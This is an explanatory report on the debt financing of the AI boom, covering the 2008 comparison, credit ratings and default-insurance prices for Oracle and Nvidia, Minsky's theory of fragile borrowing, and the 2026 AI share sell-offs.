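Barr argued in a speech on 16 November that opaque financing "can exacerbate selloffs when investor sentiment shifts", because investors struggle to tell where the risk lies. For example, one of ten funds, each worth $100, might hold loans that will lose $50. If everyone knows which fund it is, its value falls to $50 and the other nine are unaffected. If nobody knows, a calm investor would value each fund at $95, and the total loss would still be $50.

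If investors can withdraw at $100 before the loss comes to light, each has a reason to withdraw before the others, even from a sound fund. All ten funds then have to sell assets to repay them, which pushes prices down, so funds with no bad loans also lose money. Publishing each fund's holdings would protect the nine sound funds, but not the one with the bad loans.

Hedge funds could make such a fall steeper. Their borrowing is at its highest level since the data began in 2013, according to 樊, and a few funds account for much of it. A fund that has bought shares with borrowed money may have to sell when prices fall, which pushes prices down further. EconoTimes' *Fed's Barr says AI financing obligations exceed $3 trillion* (2026) reports that Barr wants banks to keep watching clients with large AI positions. He was less concerned about direct losses on AI loans, because debt still finances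 a limited part of the boom and the largest banks have plenty of capital.

### The comparison with 2008

In *The debt financing of AI and its implications for financial stability* (2026), Puga and five ECB colleagues describe similarities between AI borrowing and the last credit crisis. According to Lichtenberg, these include debt-like promises kept off the balance sheet, sales that depend on the seller's own financing, loans that outlast the assets they paid for, and borrowing that builds up outside the banks. The ECB economists also question whether bond investors still believe the hyperscalers' credit ratings.

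Citigroup's rescue of its investment vehicles shows why the first similarity worries central banks. The vehicles held assets outside the bank's balance sheet, but in December 2007 Citigroup said it would bring $49 billion of those assets onto it to avoid forced sales and downgrades. In the ECB's bad case for AI, the hyperscalers' earnings disappoint while the full debt gradually appears on their balance sheets.

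Citigroup's vehicles relied on short-term loans, so they ran out of money as soon as lenders became too worried to renew them, but a data-centre vehicle with 20-year bonds can carry on for as long as its tenant pays. Unfinished projects are more vulnerable, because a vehicle that can't sell long-term bonds when its construction loan falls due may default even if the building is sound. BIS economists say this kind of refinancing pressure is one way trouble could reach the banks that support the vehicles.

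Furman doubts a repeat of 2008 mainly because lenders are already nervous. The worst damage in 2008 came from mortgage securities that almost everyone considered safe and that firms used as security for overnight loans. Today the weakest AI borrowers pay very high interest, so their lenders know they are taking a risk. A Fed survey supports his view that lenders are nervous. In September and October, 87% of 23 market contacts named AI as a leading risk to financial stability, up from 50% in the spring.

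Nervous lenders are less likely to be ruined by unexpected losses, but they also stop lending sooner. The BIS's January bulletin called the risks to financial stability moderate. Its annual report in June warned that a sudden loss of funding could turn the investment boom into a long slump, and that a repricing of risk could hit credit markets as hard as in 2008. Furman's argument is a stronger response to fears of a banking collapse than to fears of an investment slump.

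### How much the largest companies can absorb

The best reason to expect lenders to recover most of their money is the financial strength of the companies behind the leases. The hyperscalers' operations bring in several hundred billion dollars of cash a year, and Nvidia is also highly profitable. The seven companies' recorded debt is about $800 billion. If a hyperscaler leases a data centre it doesn't need, it can normally keep paying the rent, so its shareholders bear the loss instead of the landlord's lenders.

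The Fed also thinks large technology companies may absorb losses from weaker ones through their leases, guarantees and shareholdings. That protects lenders, but the large companies then have more at stake than appears on their balance sheets. Barr estimated that large cloud companies and chip designers have invested a total of more than $100 billion in the equity of AI developers and cloud start-ups. The companies they fund depend on this money, though it is a small amount for the investors.

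The protection is incomplete because a tenant with an exit clause can hand back a building it could easily afford, and AI cloud companies don't have a large established business to fall back on. Hyperscalers have also committed much of their cash to new projects. They could free up some cash by stopping share buybacks, but if they had to cover large losses as well as rent on idle buildings, the obvious next step would be to buy fewer chips and build fewer data centres. That would make lenders safer, but chip designers and construction firms would lose sales.

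## What credit ratings and default insurance say

Lenders have two public measures of how likely an AI company is to repay them. A credit rating is an agency's graded opinion and may not change for years. The price of a credit default swap (CDS), a form of insurance against a borrower's default, moves every trading day. Both measures worsened sharply for Oracle in 2026. S&P raised Nvidia's rating in June, but the cost of insuring Nvidia's debt hit a record in July. Neither measure can show whether there is a bubble, because a company can repay its lenders while its shareholders lose most of their money. Cisco's shareholders lost most of theirs after March 2000, though the company never came close to default.

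### How an agency rates a company

S&P, Moody's and Fitch issue most of the world's credit ratings, and borrowers usually pay for their own. Analysts first assess how steady the company's industry is, how strong its position is and how much it depends on a few customers. They then compare its debt, including most leases, with its yearly earnings, usually measured as EBITDA (profit before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation). A committee considers other factors, such as cash reserves and the quality of management, before voting on the rating.

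S&P's scale runs from AAA down through AA, A, BBB, BB, B and lower grades, with plus and minus signs for the steps in between. BBB- is the lowest investment grade, and everything from BB+ down is junk. Moody's has the same steps under different names. Its Aa1, for example, corresponds to S&P's AA+.

This method is hard to apply during a construction boom. Suppose a company has $60 billion of debt and $20 billion of EBITDA, a ratio of 3. It borrows another $20 billion to build data centres, and the ratio rises to 4. If the data centres later add $8 billion a year to EBITDA, the ratio falls to about 2.9 and the company ends up slightly safer. Until then, the agency, much like shareholders, has to decide how much of that $8 billion to expect.

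Agencies also signal when a rating may change. S&P gives each rating an outlook, which looks up to two years ahead for an investment-grade company. A negative outlook means S&P sees at least a one-in-three chance of a downgrade. S&P places a rating on CreditWatch, usually after a particular event, when it sees at least an even chance of changing the rating and expects to decide within about 90 days.

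### Why the step below BBB- matters so much

A company rated BB+ is only a little more likely to default than one rated BBB-, but many investors have rules that treat BBB- bonds as investment grade and BB+ bonds as junk. A fund that tracks an investment-grade index has to sell bonds that leave the index. Insurers must hold more capital against junk bonds, and some pension funds can't own them. Junk-bond specialists then have to buy what these investors sell, and they want a lower price.

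Oracle's bonds would be hard for the junk-bond market to absorb if the company lost its investment-grade rating. Oracle has about $117 billion of bonds in Bloomberg's index of investment-grade American corporate debt, more than any other company outside finance, according to 赵 in *AI风向标！甲骨文债券CDS升至历史新高*. Ford had about $36 billion of bonds when it lost its investment-grade rating in 2020, then a record. The American junk-bond market is worth around $1.5 trillion, so Oracle would make up roughly 7% of it.

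One agency can't normally cause this by itself. Bloomberg's index uses the middle of the three agencies' ratings, so Oracle would stay in it after another S&P downgrade if Moody's and Fitch both kept the company at investment grade. Investors can also anticipate the loss of investment grade, and those who sell early spread the price fall over months. Companies can survive losing investment grade. Ford kept borrowing, and S&P restored its investment grade in 2023.

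Agencies sometimes disagree about whether a company is investment grade. When S&P raised SoftBank, a large shareholder in OpenAI, to BB+ in May 2024, just below investment grade, the Japanese agency JCR already rated it several steps higher, in the A range. S&P treats SoftBank as an investment holding company, so its rating depends on how much SoftBank's shareholdings are worth compared with its debt, and how easily it could sell them. SoftBank therefore becomes weaker by S&P's test when it swaps listed shares for a stake in OpenAI, which it can't sell on an exchange. JCR rates mainly Japanese borrowers and tends to grade them more generously than the global agencies do. A Japanese saver who relies on JCR may therefore see much less risk in SoftBank's debt than an American fund that relies on S&P.

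### Oracle's downgrade

S&P gave Oracle a negative outlook in 2025, when it calculated the company's debt at 3.3 times EBITDA. It had said that a ratio above 3.5 could lead to a downgrade. Moody's was also concerned about Oracle's $300 billion of new AI contracts, most of it from OpenAI. It saw "tremendous potential" in them but warned that Oracle was relying on a few large customers and that its debt would reach about four times EBITDA, according to AllMind's *Moody's flags risk in Oracle's $300 billion of recently signed AI contracts*. Moody's didn't change its rating at the time.

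Oracle's annual results in June 2026 supported the warnings. The company reported debt of $129.5 billion, about 4.3 times EBITDA, and had signed roughly $260 billion of data-centre leases, according to an analysis on the website of the exchange operator Euronext. S&P lowered Oracle's rating from BBB to BBB- on 9 July, according to The Next Web's *Oracle is one notch above junk after S&P downgrade*.

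S&P's main complaint was how fast Oracle's spending was growing. Oracle planned capital expenditure of $90–95 billion in the financial year ending May 2027, whereas S&P had expected $60 billion. The bond-trading platform BondbloX attributes the increase to new contracts and higher component prices. The difference matters to lenders because new contracts bring in revenue later, while higher component prices only add to Oracle's expenses. S&P also thinks Oracle's business is becoming riskier. Renting out computing made up 27% of its revenue in the year to May 2026 and may reach almost 60% two years later, reducing the share from its steadier business of selling databases and other software.

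The agency also called OpenAI a "key credit risk" for Oracle. OpenAI accounts for about half of Oracle's $638 billion of contracted business, as The Decoder's *S&P Global sees OpenAI as a "key credit risk" for Oracle* reports. If OpenAI failed, Oracle would have huge data centres and no customer to fill them. S&P considers Amazon, Google and Microsoft less exposed because they could use some of the spare capacity themselves.

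S&P follows this risk by tracking how much OpenAI has promised to pay data-centre operators and chip designers, and it treats the total as a sign of OpenAI's prospects, according to the marketing news site PPC Land. But a developer may reserve more computing either because it expects more customers or because its suppliers are offering to finance the purchase. Supplier financing would raise OpenAI's commitments without improving its ability to pay, so its revenue and cash burn would be better signs.

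Events in December supported S&P's view of the link between Oracle and OpenAI. Oracle's shares fell 7.8% on 4 December after reports that OpenAI had missed its fourth-quarter revenue goal by nearly 20%, according to BriefTea's *Oracle debt insurance hits record high as shares slide*. The yield on Oracle's 2031 bonds reached 8.47%, a level typical of junk bonds.

### Nvidia and Jensen Huang's departure

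Nvidia's rating outlook was lowered for a different reason. Jensen Huang, who had run the company since its founding, resigned as chief executive in mid-November 2026. On 18 November Moody's cut the outlook from positive to stable, according to El Financiero's *Nvidia pierde perspectiva positiva en su calificación crediticia tras salida de Huang* (2026), but left the rating at Aa1, the second-highest grade. The change means that Moody's no longer expected to raise the rating in the next 12 to 18 months. It isn't a warning of a downgrade.

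Moody's criticized Nvidia for having no formal succession plan and said Huang's exit made its strategy and financial policy uncertain. It also said that a continuing government investigation into the events behind the resignation could distract managers, and that proposed export rules could reduce sales. Raj Joshi, a senior vice-president at Moody's, came closest to discussing circular financing when he said that Nvidia's growth strategy depends on its large network of relationships in the AI industry. But he was worried that the network might suffer without Huang, not that it might be creating false demand.

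Huang soon returned to his job, but on 25 November S&P still placed Nvidia's AA rating on CreditWatch negative. *S&P Puts Nvidia's Credit Rating on Downgrade Watch* (Faisal, 2026) reports that S&P wanted to know how well the board oversees executives' conduct and saw a "key man" risk in Nvidia's dependence on Huang. The agency also thought that some directors had served so long that they might have lost their independence (Slashdot, *S&P Warns Nvidia's Board May Be Compromised*, 2026).

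S&P's stated reason for the CreditWatch placement was governance, not circular financing, so the placement shouldn't be read as a judgment on Nvidia's deals with its customers. A board that rarely challenges its chief executive may also be too quick to approve a $105 billion guarantee, but that is an inference, not a reason S&P gave. Any downgrade would probably be only one step, to AA-, which was Nvidia's rating until June.

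### What the agencies think of the boom itself

S&P's reasons for raising Nvidia's rating to AA in June are more informative about AI financing than its reasons for the November warning. S&P cited stronger-than-expected AI demand and forecast that Nvidia's revenue would grow from $216 billion in the financial year ending January 2026 to $544 billion in the year ending January 2028. One risk it listed was the AI industry's reliance on capital markets to pay for its spending, according to Asianet Newsable.

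S&P Global Ratings' *AI Infrastructure Investment To Exceed $1.3 Trillion By 2027* (2026) forecasts negative free operating cash flow across Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta, Oracle and SpaceX in both 2026 and 2027. It adds that debt, leases and guarantees are becoming more important in paying for the expansion.

S&P raised Nvidia's rating and lowered Oracle's within about a month, both because of the AI spending boom, which brings Nvidia revenue but drains Oracle's cash. Both decisions are reasonable, but Nvidia's high rating partly depends on companies with weaker ratings continuing to spend. Moody's bases Nvidia's Aa1 rating on several years of strong growth in AI infrastructure, the company's technical lead and its large cash reserves. Nvidia would keep its cash in a bust but lose that growth, so a rating that is right during the boom could be too high soon after it ends.

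### Reading the price of default insurance

The buyer of a credit default swap (CDS) pays a yearly premium, called the spread, and the seller covers the buyer's loss if the borrower defaults. At a spread of 385 basis points, or 3.85%, insuring $10 million of Oracle's bonds costs $385,000 a year. If Oracle defaulted and its bonds were then worth 40 cents on the dollar, the seller would pay $6 million.

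A seller who cared only about the average result would break even when the premium equalled the expected loss. If p is the probability of default in a year and R is the share of the debt that lenders recover, then

spread = p × (1 − R), so p = spread / (1 − R)

Assuming the usual 40% recovery, Oracle's spread of 3.85% gives a p of 3.85% divided by 0.6, or about 6.4% a year. The table does the same calculation for other dates. The July prices are from 赵 and Stan, and the June and October prices are from MarketWatch's *Why Nvidia's stock is dodging the AI credit scare* (2026). Oracle's latest price is from 东方财富网's *甲骨文5年期信用违约互换利差升至历史新高* (2026), and Nvidia's is from 财联社's *什么信号？穆迪下调英伟达评级展望* (2026). The prices come from different data services, so small differences between them mean little.

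| Five-year CDS, in basis points (implied yearly chance of default) | 2 June | July | 8 October | Latest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 151 (2.5%) | 198 (3.3%) | 252 (4.2%) | 385 (6.4%), 4 December |
| Nvidia | 40 (0.7%) | 82 (1.4%) | 84 (1.4%) | 121 (2.0%), 18 November |
| Broadcom | 41 (0.7%) | | 132 (2.2%) | |

The recovery rate is a guess, and the estimated chance of default depends on it. If lenders expected to recover only 20% of Oracle's debt, the same spread would imply a 4.8% chance of default a year. At 60%, it would imply 9.6%. The implied chance rises with the recovery rate because the seller of the insurance loses less on each default, so defaults must be more likely to justify the same spread.

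The price of insuring Nvidia's debt against default fell by about 20 basis points in the week Huang resigned. Traders had been worried about the company taking on more debt, and they thought it might borrow less without him. Moody's had been considering whether to raise Nvidia's rating, but it lowered its outlook because it saw new uncertainty in his resignation. Huang was back by 25 November, so there was little time to see whether either view was right.

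Share prices have also sometimes given a different signal. Between 2 June and 8 October, Nvidia's CDS spread doubled but its shares held up, while Broadcom's shares fell by about 25% and Oracle's by more than 40%. Michael Kramer, a fund manager writing in MarketWatch, attributes this to profit forecasts, which rose fastest at Nvidia. Rent guarantees may be another reason. If Nvidia guarantees a customer's rent and the customer prospers, shareholders gain from the extra chip sales, but bondholders receive the same interest as before. If the customer fails, both are worse off. Taking on more of these guarantees can therefore make a company more attractive to shareholders but less attractive to lenders.

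### Why the implied odds are too high

Taken literally, Oracle's default-insurance spread in December implies a 28% chance of default within five years, and Nvidia's in November implies about 10%. A 10% chance is hard to believe for a company as profitable as Nvidia. Only about 0.3% of companies rated AA have defaulted within five years.

The formula gives such high numbers because it assumes that sellers are content to break even. Sellers also want to be paid for taking the risk, especially when the loss would come at a bad time. Oracle is most likely to default in a general AI slump, when the seller's other investments would also be losing money. In *Bond Prices, Default Probabilities and Risk Premiums* (2005), John Hull, Mirela Predescu and Alan White found that bond prices implied about five times as many defaults as had happened among companies in the lowest investment-grade category,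 and about twice as many in the category just below. If those ratios still hold, Oracle's true risk of default is between 1% and 3% a year, which is still high for an investment-grade company.

Supply and demand also push the price up. A bank that has lent money to build data centres for Oracle may buy a CDS on Oracle to offset part of its risk, whatever it thinks of the price. Other buyers don't expect a default and only want to profit if investors grow more anxious. Someone who insured $10 million of Oracle's debt in mid-July could have sold the contract in early December for a gain of about $700,000, though Oracle had paid all its debts on time. Nvidia's CDS has been actively traded only since November 2025, according to Stan, so a few large orders may move its price a lot.

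The whole market for credit default swaps (CDS) is also fairly small. Reuters' *Why are credit default swaps unnerving AI investors?* (2026) puts CDS on individual borrowers at about $9 trillion, compared with more than $150 trillion of bonds. The largest share of those swaps covers government debt. Reuters also noted in October that none of the companies whose default insurance had become more expensive had defaulted or signalled that it might.

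Changes in the price of default insurance are more informative than its level, because every quotation includes the seller's reward for taking on risk. If the odds of an Oracle default had not changed since June, that reward would need to have grown about two and a half times to explain the December price. It probably did grow somewhat, since insurance on other AI companies also became more expensive. But Oracle's spread rose by more than 130 basis points between 8 October and 4 December, and the news about OpenAI on 4 December was a good reason to think that a default had become more likely.

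### How a downgrade can make things worse

A lower rating makes new borrowing more expensive. The interest rates on Oracle's existing bonds mostly stay the same, but every extra percentage point on $10 billion of new debt costs it $100 million a year, which is painful but not ruinous. If the yearly cost of capital rose from 10% to 13%, $100 billion of chips with a five-year life would have to earn $28.4 billion a year instead of $26.4 billion. An 8% fall in rental prices would do about as much harm. The bigger danger is that lenders refuse to lend at any interest rate while data centres are still half-built.

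The cost also spreads to companies that the agency hasn't downgraded. Lenders to a developer that is building for Oracle will charge more if they trust Oracle's rent less. Guarantees lose value in the same way when the guarantor weakens. Nvidia could lose one step from AA without anyone doubting its promises, though a severe AI slump would be a harder test. (A good rating works in the other direction: OpenAI could free Nvidia from its guarantee in Ohio by earning one.)

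Some contracts require a borrower to post collateral or repay early if its credit rating falls below a certain level. Enron, the American energy trader that collapsed in 2001, had many such contracts. When S&P cut its rating to BBB- on 9 November that year, a $690 million debt fell due early. A further cut, to below investment grade, risked making another $3.9 billion due early. The rating agencies knew that another downgrade might bankrupt the company, which gave them a reason to hesitate and made the rating less useful as a warning.

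Clauses of this kind would be a bigger threat to AI cloud companies than to the cash-rich hyperscalers.

### Whether ratings lead or follow trouble

All three agencies rated Enron investment grade until 28 November 2001, four days before it filed for bankruptcy. WorldCom, a telecoms company, kept its investment grade until May 2002 and went bankrupt in July. Both companies had falsified the accounts the agencies relied on, but investors with the same accounts were already selling the bonds at steep discounts.

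Ratings have a much better record in ordinary times. Over several decades, about 1.5% of companies rated BBB have defaulted within five years, compared with about 17% of those rated B. Ratings are good at ranking borrowers but slow to change after news. Some of this delay is deliberate, because agencies try to look past temporary swings. A rating that followed every scare would force funds to sell bonds and then buy them back.

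Oracle's case fits this pattern only in part. S&P's negative outlook came about a year before the downgrade, and Moody's warning about leverage proved roughly right, so the agencies saw the problem early. But the rating lagged the market. Oracle's CDS price had already reached 198 basis points on 27 March, more than three months before the downgrade, and by July its ten-year bonds yielded closer to junk than to investment grade. According to 赵, S&P admitted that it had repeatedly underestimated Oracle's upfront spending needs. For Oracle, at least, the outlook was more informative than the letter grade.

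CDS prices move sooner than credit ratings, but they give false alarms. In October 2008 the spread on Morgan Stanley, an American investment bank, went above 1,000 basis points, which implied at least a one-in-six chance of default within a year. The bank survived with help from the government and a Japanese investor.

The agencies' worst failure involved mortgage securities, not companies. Moody's gave its top rating to thousands of these securities in 2006 and later downgraded 83% of them, according to the official American inquiry into the financial crisis. Each security contained mortgages from many places, and the agencies assumed in their models that house prices would not fall everywhere at once. Bonds backed by data centres resemble these securities more closely than Nvidia or Microsoft does. An investor could own bonds from twenty data centres in ten states and still depend on the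 same few tenants to pay the rent at most of them.

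## How a fall in AI shares starts and spreads

AI shares fell sharply in late July 2026 and again between October and December. Both times, the cost of insuring some AI companies' debt rose and Asian share markets fell too. A drop in share prices can turn into a financial crisis if it leads to forced selling and failed funding. By early December there was little sign of either, although some of the conditions for both exist.

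### What could start a fall

Share prices depend on what investors expect, so even a fast-growing company can disappoint them. OpenAI's revenue was running at about $50 billion a year at the end of November, according to Wall Street Journal figures quoted in The Brussels Times' *Wall Street ends in the red as tech stocks stumble* (2026). That was about 25% above its third-quarter rate but nearly 20% below its target. Shares in AMD, Broadcom and Nvidia, which all have deals to supply OpenAI with chips, each fell about 8% on 4 December.

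A fall could also start when a large company cuts its spending plans. Suppose five hyperscalers buy equal amounts of chips and one reduces its orders by a quarter. Chip designers lose only 5% of their hyperscaler sales, but investors will wonder whether that company has noticed weak demand before the others. The other four also feel less pressure to keep up, and shareholders may reward them for making cuts too. When Meta lowered its spending plans and announced a $40 billion share buyback in February 2023, its shares rose 23% in a day. But a cut would do little harm if computing were still scarce and a competitor took over the orders.

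A refinancing would probably fail first at a smaller company, such as a developer that can't replace its construction loan. If its lenders had to sell a half-finished data centre cheaply, lenders to similar projects would charge more or withdraw. A stronger company can make a default less likely by guaranteeing the smaller company's payments. 龙 reports that Google, for example, has agreed to guarantee Anthropic's lease payments at five sites, supporting about $35 billion of loans. But Google then shares the loss if Anthropic can't pay.

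Shares of fast-growing AI companies are especially sensitive to higher interest rates, which raise borrowing costs and lower the present value of distant profits. The ten-year US government bond yielded 5.08% on 2 December, and traders expected the Federal Reserve to raise rates a week later, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks end mixed as rotation continues* (2026).

When power or construction is delayed, the owner of the idle equipment loses money. The typical data center campus Van Nieuwerburgh describes has $5.6 billion of computing equipment. If that equipment lasts five years and investors want a 10% return, it has to earn about $1.5 billion a year. If the chips arrive a year before the electricity, the owner loses roughly that amount, because the chips become outdated even while they sit unused.

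If the whole industry builds data centres more slowly, chip designers sell less, but owners of working data centres can charge more. Share prices on 5 November partly fit this pattern. *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that investors feared new limits on data-centre construction, and that AMD fell 17.3% and Nvidia 9.3%, while Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Alphabet fell between 2% and 4%. CoreWeave, which rents out data centres but needs to build many more, fell 9.8%.

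### What makes a fall bigger

When prices fall, some investors have to sell regardless of their view of AI. Suppose a hedge fund has $100 million of its own money, borrows $200 million and buys $300 million of shares. Its lender allows at most two dollars of debt for each dollar of the fund's own money. If the shares fall by 10%, the holding is worth $270 million and the fund's own money shrinks to $70 million, enough to support only $210 million of shares. The lender makes a margin call, a demand for more cash or less debt. If the fund has no spare cash, it must sell $60 million of shares, more than a fifth of its holding. The sale lowers prices further and may trigger margin calls at other funds.

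Hedge funds held $13.7 trillion of assets in the third quarter of 2025, 15% more than a year earlier, according to the Federal Reserve's *Leverage in the Financial Sector*. Much of their record borrowing pays for trades in government bonds and interest-rate contracts, so their total borrowing is a poor guide to how much they have borrowed to buy AI shares.

Private-credit funds face withdrawals instead of margin calls. Many cap total withdrawals at 5% of the fund each quarter. If investors who own 15% of the fund ask to leave, each gets a third of their money, and next time they may ask for more than they need. Even with the cap, the fund needs cash to pay departing investors, so it makes fewer new loans. Data-centre developers can therefore run short of credit before any borrower has defaulted.

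These funds can also draw on credit lines from banks. At the end of 2025, banks had committed $2.6 trillion of credit to other financial firms, about a quarter of it to private equity, business development companies and other private-credit funds. Some of those credit lines are probably unused, so banks could end up lending more to the funds just as the funds' own loans became riskier.

Index funds amplify a fall less directly. A fund that holds companies in proportion to their market value doesn't have to sell Nvidia when the share price drops, because Nvidia's weight falls equally in the fund and the index. But when savers withdraw money, the fund sells a little of every company it holds. About two-thirds of the money withdrawn from an S&P 500 fund comes from selling companies outside the Magnificent Seven, so withdrawals prompted by a scare about AI can push down the shares of a food company.

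Very large share offerings add another risk, which Scommegna (2026) examines for the ECB in *Financial stability risks from large IPOs, equity issuance and passive investing*. When a company as large as Anthropic joins an index, funds that track the index have to buy its shares at the market price and sell some of their other shares to pay for them. Many indexes count only shares that are free to trade, so the funds buy more when early investors and staff become free to sell. Savers can end up buying at a price that doesn't last. SpaceX's shares rose by nearly 50% in their first three days of trading but were below the offering price a month later (NPR, *S&P 500 sinks 3.7% and the Nasdaq composite goes negative*, 2026), a loss of about a third for anyone who had to buy at the top.

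Lower share prices also make new funding more expensive. An AI cloud company with 400 million shares can raise $10 billion by selling 100 million new ones at $100, which leaves its existing owners with 80% of the company. At $50, it has to sell 200 million, and they keep only 67%. The company may buy fewer chips instead. Its supplier then sells less, the supplier's shares fall, and it has less money to invest in customers. Nvidia matters here because its cash has helped companies across the industry grow, according to the Associated Press' *More drops for Nvidia and other AI stocks* (2026). This process takes months, whereas a margin call takes days, but it affects the economy more directly because it reduces orders.

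### Minsky's theory of fragile borrowing

The economist Hyman Minsky argued that stable times make the financial system fragile. In *The Financial Instability Hypothesis* (1992), he classified borrowers by how their income compares with their debt payments. Suppose a company owes $1 billion at 8% interest and has to repay it over five years. It would pay about $250 million a year in principal and interest.

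| Yearly income | What the company can pay | Minsky's term |
|---|---|---|
| $300 million | Interest and repayments | Hedge finance (unrelated to hedge funds) |
| $100 million | The $80 million of interest, but not the repayments | Speculative finance |
| $50 million | Not even the interest | Ponzi finance (not necessarily fraud) |

A speculative borrower has to keep replacing old loans with new ones, while a Ponzi borrower needs its debt to grow or its assets to rise in price. After several years with few defaults, lenders accept smaller safety margins, and companies that borrowed heavily have often done better than cautious ones. More companies then move from hedge finance towards Ponzi finance.

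By that stage a modest shock can do a lot of damage. If the company with $100 million of income has to renew its debt at 11%, its interest bill rises to $110 million and it becomes a Ponzi borrower, even though its business hasn't changed. Companies in that position sell assets to pay their debts, which lowers asset prices and makes lenders less willing to renew other companies' loans.

The hyperscalers with large profits are still hedge borrowers. Capital expenditure uses up nearly all their operating cash, but they could stop ordering chips and pay their debts from advertising, software and existing cloud services. They now borrow about a third of what they spend on capital projects, which is a move in the direction Minsky described, but they started from a very safe position. Oracle and the AI cloud companies are closer to speculative finance, because they need new loans before their data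 centres earn enough to repay the old ones. OpenAI, which expects to burn $45 billion of cash in 2026, resembles a Ponzi borrower, except that much of its money comes from selling shares and doesn't have to be repaid.

Guarantees blur these categories. Nvidia can easily pay its own debts, but its Ohio guarantee exposes it to a much weaker borrower.

Minsky's account of lenders' psychology fits the AI boom less well. He expected calm periods to make lenders careless, but in July some lenders to AI projects were already charging rates typical of junk bonds. Companies are borrowing more mainly because the data centres they want cost more than their businesses bring in.

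Krugman compares the end of a boom to the moment when Wile E. Coyote looks down and realises he has run off a cliff. Investors and lenders can lose confidence that suddenly even if nobody is forced to sell. If most owners of AI shares can afford to keep them, prices may fall a long way and then settle. Minsky's downward spiral requires borrowers who have to sell to repay their debts and can't wait for prices to recover.

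### The July fall

The July fall began with news about financing rather than sales. Nvidia's shares fell 5% on 27 July after reports that it might guarantee about $250 billion of financing for OpenAI. AMD and ASML, a Dutch maker of chipmaking machines, fell about as much. Apple, which has spent cautiously on AI, gained more than 1% and overtook Nvidia as the world's most valuable company. Around the same time, the price of insurance against default reached record highs for Oracle, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Broadcom and SpaceX, so investors' worry had spread well beyond Nvidia.

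The fall was worse in South Korea the next day. The Kospi, the country's main share index, fell nearly 8% at one point, SK Hynix 11.1% and Samsung 9.5%, and the exchange temporarily halted automated sell orders. Han Ji-young, an analyst at Kiwoom Securities, named two causes besides AI financing. One was Kimi K3, a cheap Chinese open-weight model that might reduce demand for computing. The other was the stock-market listing of CXMT, a Chinese memory maker that competes with Samsung and SK Hynix. Competition from CXMT may explain why Seoul fell so much further than the main index of American-listed chip shares, which lost only 2.2% on Monday.

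Prices recovered within about ten weeks. In August Nvidia signed a much smaller guarantee than the press had expected. Nvidia's market value rose from $4.75 trillion on 27 July to a record of about $5.7 trillion around the start of October.

### The autumn sell-off

The S&P 500 and the Nasdaq Composite, which contains many technology companies, reached records on 6 October. The table shows four days of heavy selling after that, with figures from Stanciuc, NPR, The Brussels Times and 于文凯's *美联储主席警告* (2026).

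| | 5 November | 16 November | 20 November | 4 December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main news | Possible limits on data centres | Nvidia's leadership crisis | Doubts about AI spending | OpenAI's missed revenue target |
| Nasdaq Composite | −5.5% | −2.5% | −5.3% | −2.4% |
| S&P 500 | −4.4% | −1.9% | −3.7% | −1.5% |
| Dow Jones | −3.4% | −1.4% | −1.9% | −0.8% |
| Nvidia | −9.3% | −4.1% | −13.8% | −7.8% |

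The Nasdaq entered a correction on 5 November, when it closed 11.9% below its record. Commentators blamed the midterm elections two days earlier, in which candidates who wanted to slow data-centre construction won. The results alone don't explain the timing, because the Dow rose 3% the day after the vote. By 8 November, Krugman's index of hyperscaler shares was 27% below its peak. The four largest hyperscalers lost little on 5 November, so much of that decline probably happened on other days.

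Jensen Huang's resignation from Nvidia then gave investors another reason to sell. Other chip companies' shares rose at first because traders thought these companies might take business from Nvidia. By 16 November those shares were falling too, a sign that investors had begun to see a problem for the whole industry. The Nasdaq closed that day more than 10% below its record.

The S&P 500 entered a correction on 20 November. The Nasdaq-100 briefly fell more than 20% below its recent high, the usual definition of a bear market, according to Inquisitr's *S&P 500 and Dow enter correction as AI stocks sell off* (2026). Investors also worried about tighter limits on chip exports.

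Nvidia's shares rose by more than 30% on 23 November after the company reinstated Huang, then fell for two days (郑, 2026, *两大信用评级机构最新发声！英伟达标普信用评级或90天内下调*). On 25 November the S&P 500 was down 3.2% at one point but ended 0.3% lower (ABC News, 2026, *How major US stock indexes fared Wednesday 11/25/2026*). The quick recovery suggests that many investors were willing to buy and few funds were forced to sell.

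AI shares recovered at the start of December but fell because of reports on 4 December that OpenAI had missed its revenue target and that Nvidia would file its quarterly accounts late. The Straits Times' *Wall Street records sharp drop as Nvidia sparks fresh AI worries* (2026) also mentions weak employment figures, which led traders to expect fewer interest-rate rises in 2027. The Nasdaq ended 4 December at about 24,190, around 12% below its record, based on the previous day's close in 新华社's *纽约股市三大股指3日涨跌不一* (2026).

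### Separating AI from other causes

The Nasdaq was at almost the same level on 4 December as on 5 November, before Huang resigned. Nvidia's leadership crisis therefore probably explains part of the low on 20 November, but not the correction before it. Nvidia lost a quarter to a third of its value after the scandal over Huang began, and recovered most of that on the day he returned.

On the days of the worst share falls, the ten-year yield also fell, from 4.90% to 4.84% on 5 November and from 5.04% to 4.93% on 20 November, as investors moved money from shares into government bonds. This suggests that rising bond yields did not cause those falls, since yields would normally have gone up on the same days if they had.

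Yields still put pressure on share prices, but more slowly. They rose by about a quarter of a percentage point between 5 November and 2 December. If investors' required return had risen as much, the textbook formula for share values would imply a fall of about 8% in the S&P 500. The index instead rose slightly, so investors either became more hopeful about profits or accepted less extra return for holding shares.

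The energy shock from the war with Iran also doesn't explain the timing. Oil rose by only 0.6% on 20 November, when American-listed chip shares lost almost 11%. On 1 December oil rose by nearly 5% after attacks on ships, and the Nasdaq still gained 1.3%, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close higher as AI rally extends into December* (2026). Expensive energy still raises inflation, which leads central banks to increase interest rates. The ECB thinks optimism about AI has partly offset the damage from the energy shock, so if that optimism faded, the economy would feel more of the shock.

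Doubts about AI spending are the most likely main cause of the autumn fall. Richard Saperstein, chief investment officer at Treasury Partners, blamed slower data-centre construction, scarcer funding and weaker growth in technology profits.

### How far the damage spread

The fall spread quickly to companies that supply data centres. On 20 November Bloom Energy, which makes fuel cells, lost 15.3% and Corning, which makes optical fibre, lost 10.9%. The main Japanese and South Korean indexes each fell more than 5%.

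Most American shares outside technology rose that day. The cereal maker General Mills gained 3.7% and the homebuilder Lennar 1%, which is hard to explain if investors were withdrawing large sums from index funds. The selling also became more concentrated in technology. The Dow lost more than half as much as the Nasdaq on 5 and 16 November, but only about a third as much on 20 November and 4 December. Still, the Dow fell by about 11% between 4 and 20 November. Nvidia and other technology companies in the index account for some of that, but the rest of the market probably fell too.

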